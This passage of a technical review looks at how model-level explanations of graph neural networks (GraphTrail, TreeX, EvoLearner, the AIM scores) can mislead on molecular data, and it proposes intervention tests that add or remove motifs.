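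Sapkota and colleagues attribute their rules' high recall to the greater expressiveness of logical rules, including the ability to count. But the published precision and recall imply that EvoLearner's rules classified about nine in ten molecules as mutagenic, which produces high recall without any counting. The same figures imply that the GNN classified about two-thirds of the molecules as mutagenic, so a rule that labelled every molecule mutagenic would have scored about 66 per cent. Even when a rule language can express counts, the learner may not find the right ones.

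A molecule can also contain more copies of a fragment than of the motif within it. Nitrobenzene has one nitro group, but it contains the fragment "two bonded carbons, one of which carries a nitro group" twice, because the carbon with the nitro group has a carbon neighbour on each side. A rule that requires two copies of this fragment would accept a molecule with a single nitro group.

### Rare cases

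A rare pattern can be lost during grouping, as the k-means calculation for TreeX showed, but it can also be lost when every concept is clean. Under GraphTrail's length penalty $\alpha$, extending a formula by "or ($A$ and $B$ and $C$)" adds three variables and three operators, which increases the penalty by $6\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 2, the search will add the clause only if it corrects more than 12 disagreements with the GNN. The GNN may treat a group of ten molecules differently for a consistent reason, but the search will still select the shorter formula, which disagrees with the GNN on all ten.

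The pictures favour common cases too. To illustrate a concept, the revised TreeX keeps only the subgraphs with the most common numbers of nodes and edges, then those with the most common maximum and average number of neighbours, and picks the one closest to the cluster's centre. This guards against an odd example representing the whole cluster, but it also means that subgraphs of a less common size are never shown, even if they are the dangerous ones.

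Fidelity barely changes with such losses. If 6 graphs in 1,000 follow an exception, leaving the exception out of the rule lowers fidelity by at most 0.6 points, which is less than the usual difference between training runs. A separate score for each known type of graph would reveal the loss. Azzolin and colleagues used a similar breakdown by motif to find their GNN's mistake on graphs with three motifs. With real data, someone has to suspect that a rare type exists before they can score it separately.

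### Different subgraphs with the same computation trees

There may also be no single correct subgraph to show. Cyclopropane is a ring of three carbons and cyclohexane a ring of six. In both molecules, each carbon is bonded to two carbons and two hydrogens, and each hydrogen to one carbon. If the GNN's inputs are only atoms and bonds, a carbon has the same computation tree in either molecule, however many layers the GNN has. Mean pooling then gives the two molecules identical vectors, while sum pooling gives cyclohexane a vector twice that of cyclopropane.

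A three-layer GNN can't even tell these carbons from the middle carbon of heptane, a straight chain of seven carbons. The chain's ends are three bonds away, so the tree includes the end carbons but not the fact that the chain stops there. If a formula uses this tree as a concept, an illustration of it could show a small ring, a large ring or a chain. The formula's concept-space fidelity would be the same each time, because the test only checks whether the tree is present.

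Armgaan and colleagues point out that replacing each subgraph in any subgraph rule with another that produces the same set of computation trees gives a new formula with identical fidelity. They see a conflict between readability and faithfulness, because the GNN processes computation trees but people understand subgraphs. GraphTrail's choice of the most frequent neighbourhood is sensible for a reader, but it reflects the dataset rather than the GNN.

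Data-grounded fidelity does differ between the pictures, since a molecule with a six-carbon ring need not contain a three-carbon one. If large rings are more common in the dataset, the large ring will probably score higher, even though the GNN can't recognise ring size in this case. The conflict is less severe if the explanation shows several interchangeable subgraphs side by side. A chemist who saw a ring and a chain under the same concept would learn that the GNN does not distinguish them, which is more useful than seeing a single picture.

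### Adding and removing the named motif

Agreement on a dataset tests a rule only on the combinations of concepts that occur there. GraphTrail uses about 50 trees as concepts on most datasets, and since each can be present or absent, there are $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) combinations. Many of these can't occur in a molecule, but the Mutagenicity training set has only about 3,000 molecules, so it can cover very few of the rest. The formula also gives answers for the untested combinations. These answers matter most for new kinds of compounds, where a chemist would have the most use for an explanation.

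An intervention test creates some of the missing combinations:

1. Choose graphs on which the rule and the GNN agree.
2. Add or remove a motif named in the rule, and leave the rest of the graph alone.
3. Run the GNN on the edited graph and apply the rule to it.
4. Make a control edit of similar size that affects none of the rule's motifs.
5. Report how often the rule and the GNN still agree, with separate figures for additions, removals and controls.

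None of the tests of class rules described so far does this. Additions matter because removals alone can miss an error. For example, the rules "exactly two motifs" and "at least two motifs" both predict class 1 for a graph with a house and a grid, and both predict class 0 if the grid is removed. If a wheel is added instead, "exactly two" predicts class 0 and "at least two" predicts class 1, so the GNN's answer shows which rule describes it better.

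An edit to a molecule should leave a valid compound. Replacing the nitro group in nitrobenzene with a hydrogen gives benzene, and the reverse edit adds the group. Deleting only the bonds of the nitro group would leave a nitrogen and two oxygens as disconnected atoms, and the pooling step would still include their vectors.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that even removing an edge can mean two things. The edge can be deleted from the graph, so that the GNN recalculates everything that depends on the number of neighbours, or it can be kept with its message set to zero. Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, and two of those edges are removed. The remaining message has a weight of 1 if the edges are deleted, but keeps its old weight of 1/3 if their messages are set to zero.

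Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two interventions are equivalent for GINs with sum aggregation, and their nine tests on GINs confirm this to within rounding error. For GCNs and GATv2s (a newer form of GAT), they ranked edges by importance under each intervention, then scored each ranking under both. In 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and GNN, each ranking scored better under the intervention used to build it. An explanation can therefore look better simply because it was built and tested with the same intervention.

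Di Mauro and colleagues don't consider either deletion or suppression correct in general, since the choice depends on the question. A class rule concerns whether a motif is present in the graph, so real deletion seems the better match, but it can produce implausible molecules. Suppression can produce internal states that never occurred in training. Di Mauro and colleagues also caution that a large effect shows only that the output is sensitive to that intervention. The control edits help with this problem. If swapping a hydrogen for a harmless group changes the GNN's prediction as often as removing the nitro group does, the test provides little evidence about nitro groups.

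The revised TreeX includes a similar-looking test, but like GraphOracle's masking, it leaves the molecule unchanged. The test removes one rule's contribution from the explainer and recalculates the explainer's output. If TreeX had learned the misleading rule about fused rings described in the first section, removing that rule would change the output considerably, even though the GNN never used the rings.

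### What the AIM framework measures

AIM, which Proszewska and Siddharth published in 2026, is the closest thing to a standard test for model-level explanations. The name stands for accuracy, instance-level and model-level explanations. Four of its ten scores concern the model level, and they apply to models with built-in concepts. The concepts are either prototypes or graph filters, which are small learned graphs that a graph kernel network compares with its input.

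- A2 takes each true motif, finds the most similar concept, and measures how many edits would turn one into the other.
- M1 randomly changes the node features of the concepts and checks how much the model's local explanations change.
- M2 does the same with the concepts' edges.
- M3 measures how strongly the concepts' similarity scores correlate across the dataset, as a sign of redundancy.

AIM rescales each score so that higher is better. For the three existing models with built-in concepts, A2 was between 0.68 and 0.83 on the datasets with known motifs. The other scores were less encouraging, because altering the concepts often had little effect on the local explanations and many concepts overlapped. Proszewska and Siddharth suggest that the models may not use their concepts as effectively as intended. These results led them to develop XGKN, which did better on several scores.

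The scores also have weaknesses. A2 counts only the best match to each true motif, so adding wrong concepts never lowers it. M1 and M2 depend on the local explanation, not the prediction. If altering a concept flips the model's answer from "mutagenic" to "non-mutagenic" but the explainer still highlights the same atoms, both scores indicate that the concept hardly matters. The printed formula for M3 divides by twice the number of concept pairs, possibly a misprint, so even a set of identical concepts would get 0.5 instead of 0.

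AIM also has no model-level score for an ordinary GNN explained after training, which is the case GLGExplainer, GraphTrail and LogicXGNN address. AIM doesn't test how a rule combines concepts, whether a motif's absence matters, or how many copies are needed. An explanation of BAMultiShapes could show a perfect house, grid and wheel, assign every combination of them to the wrong class, and still get the maximum A2 score.
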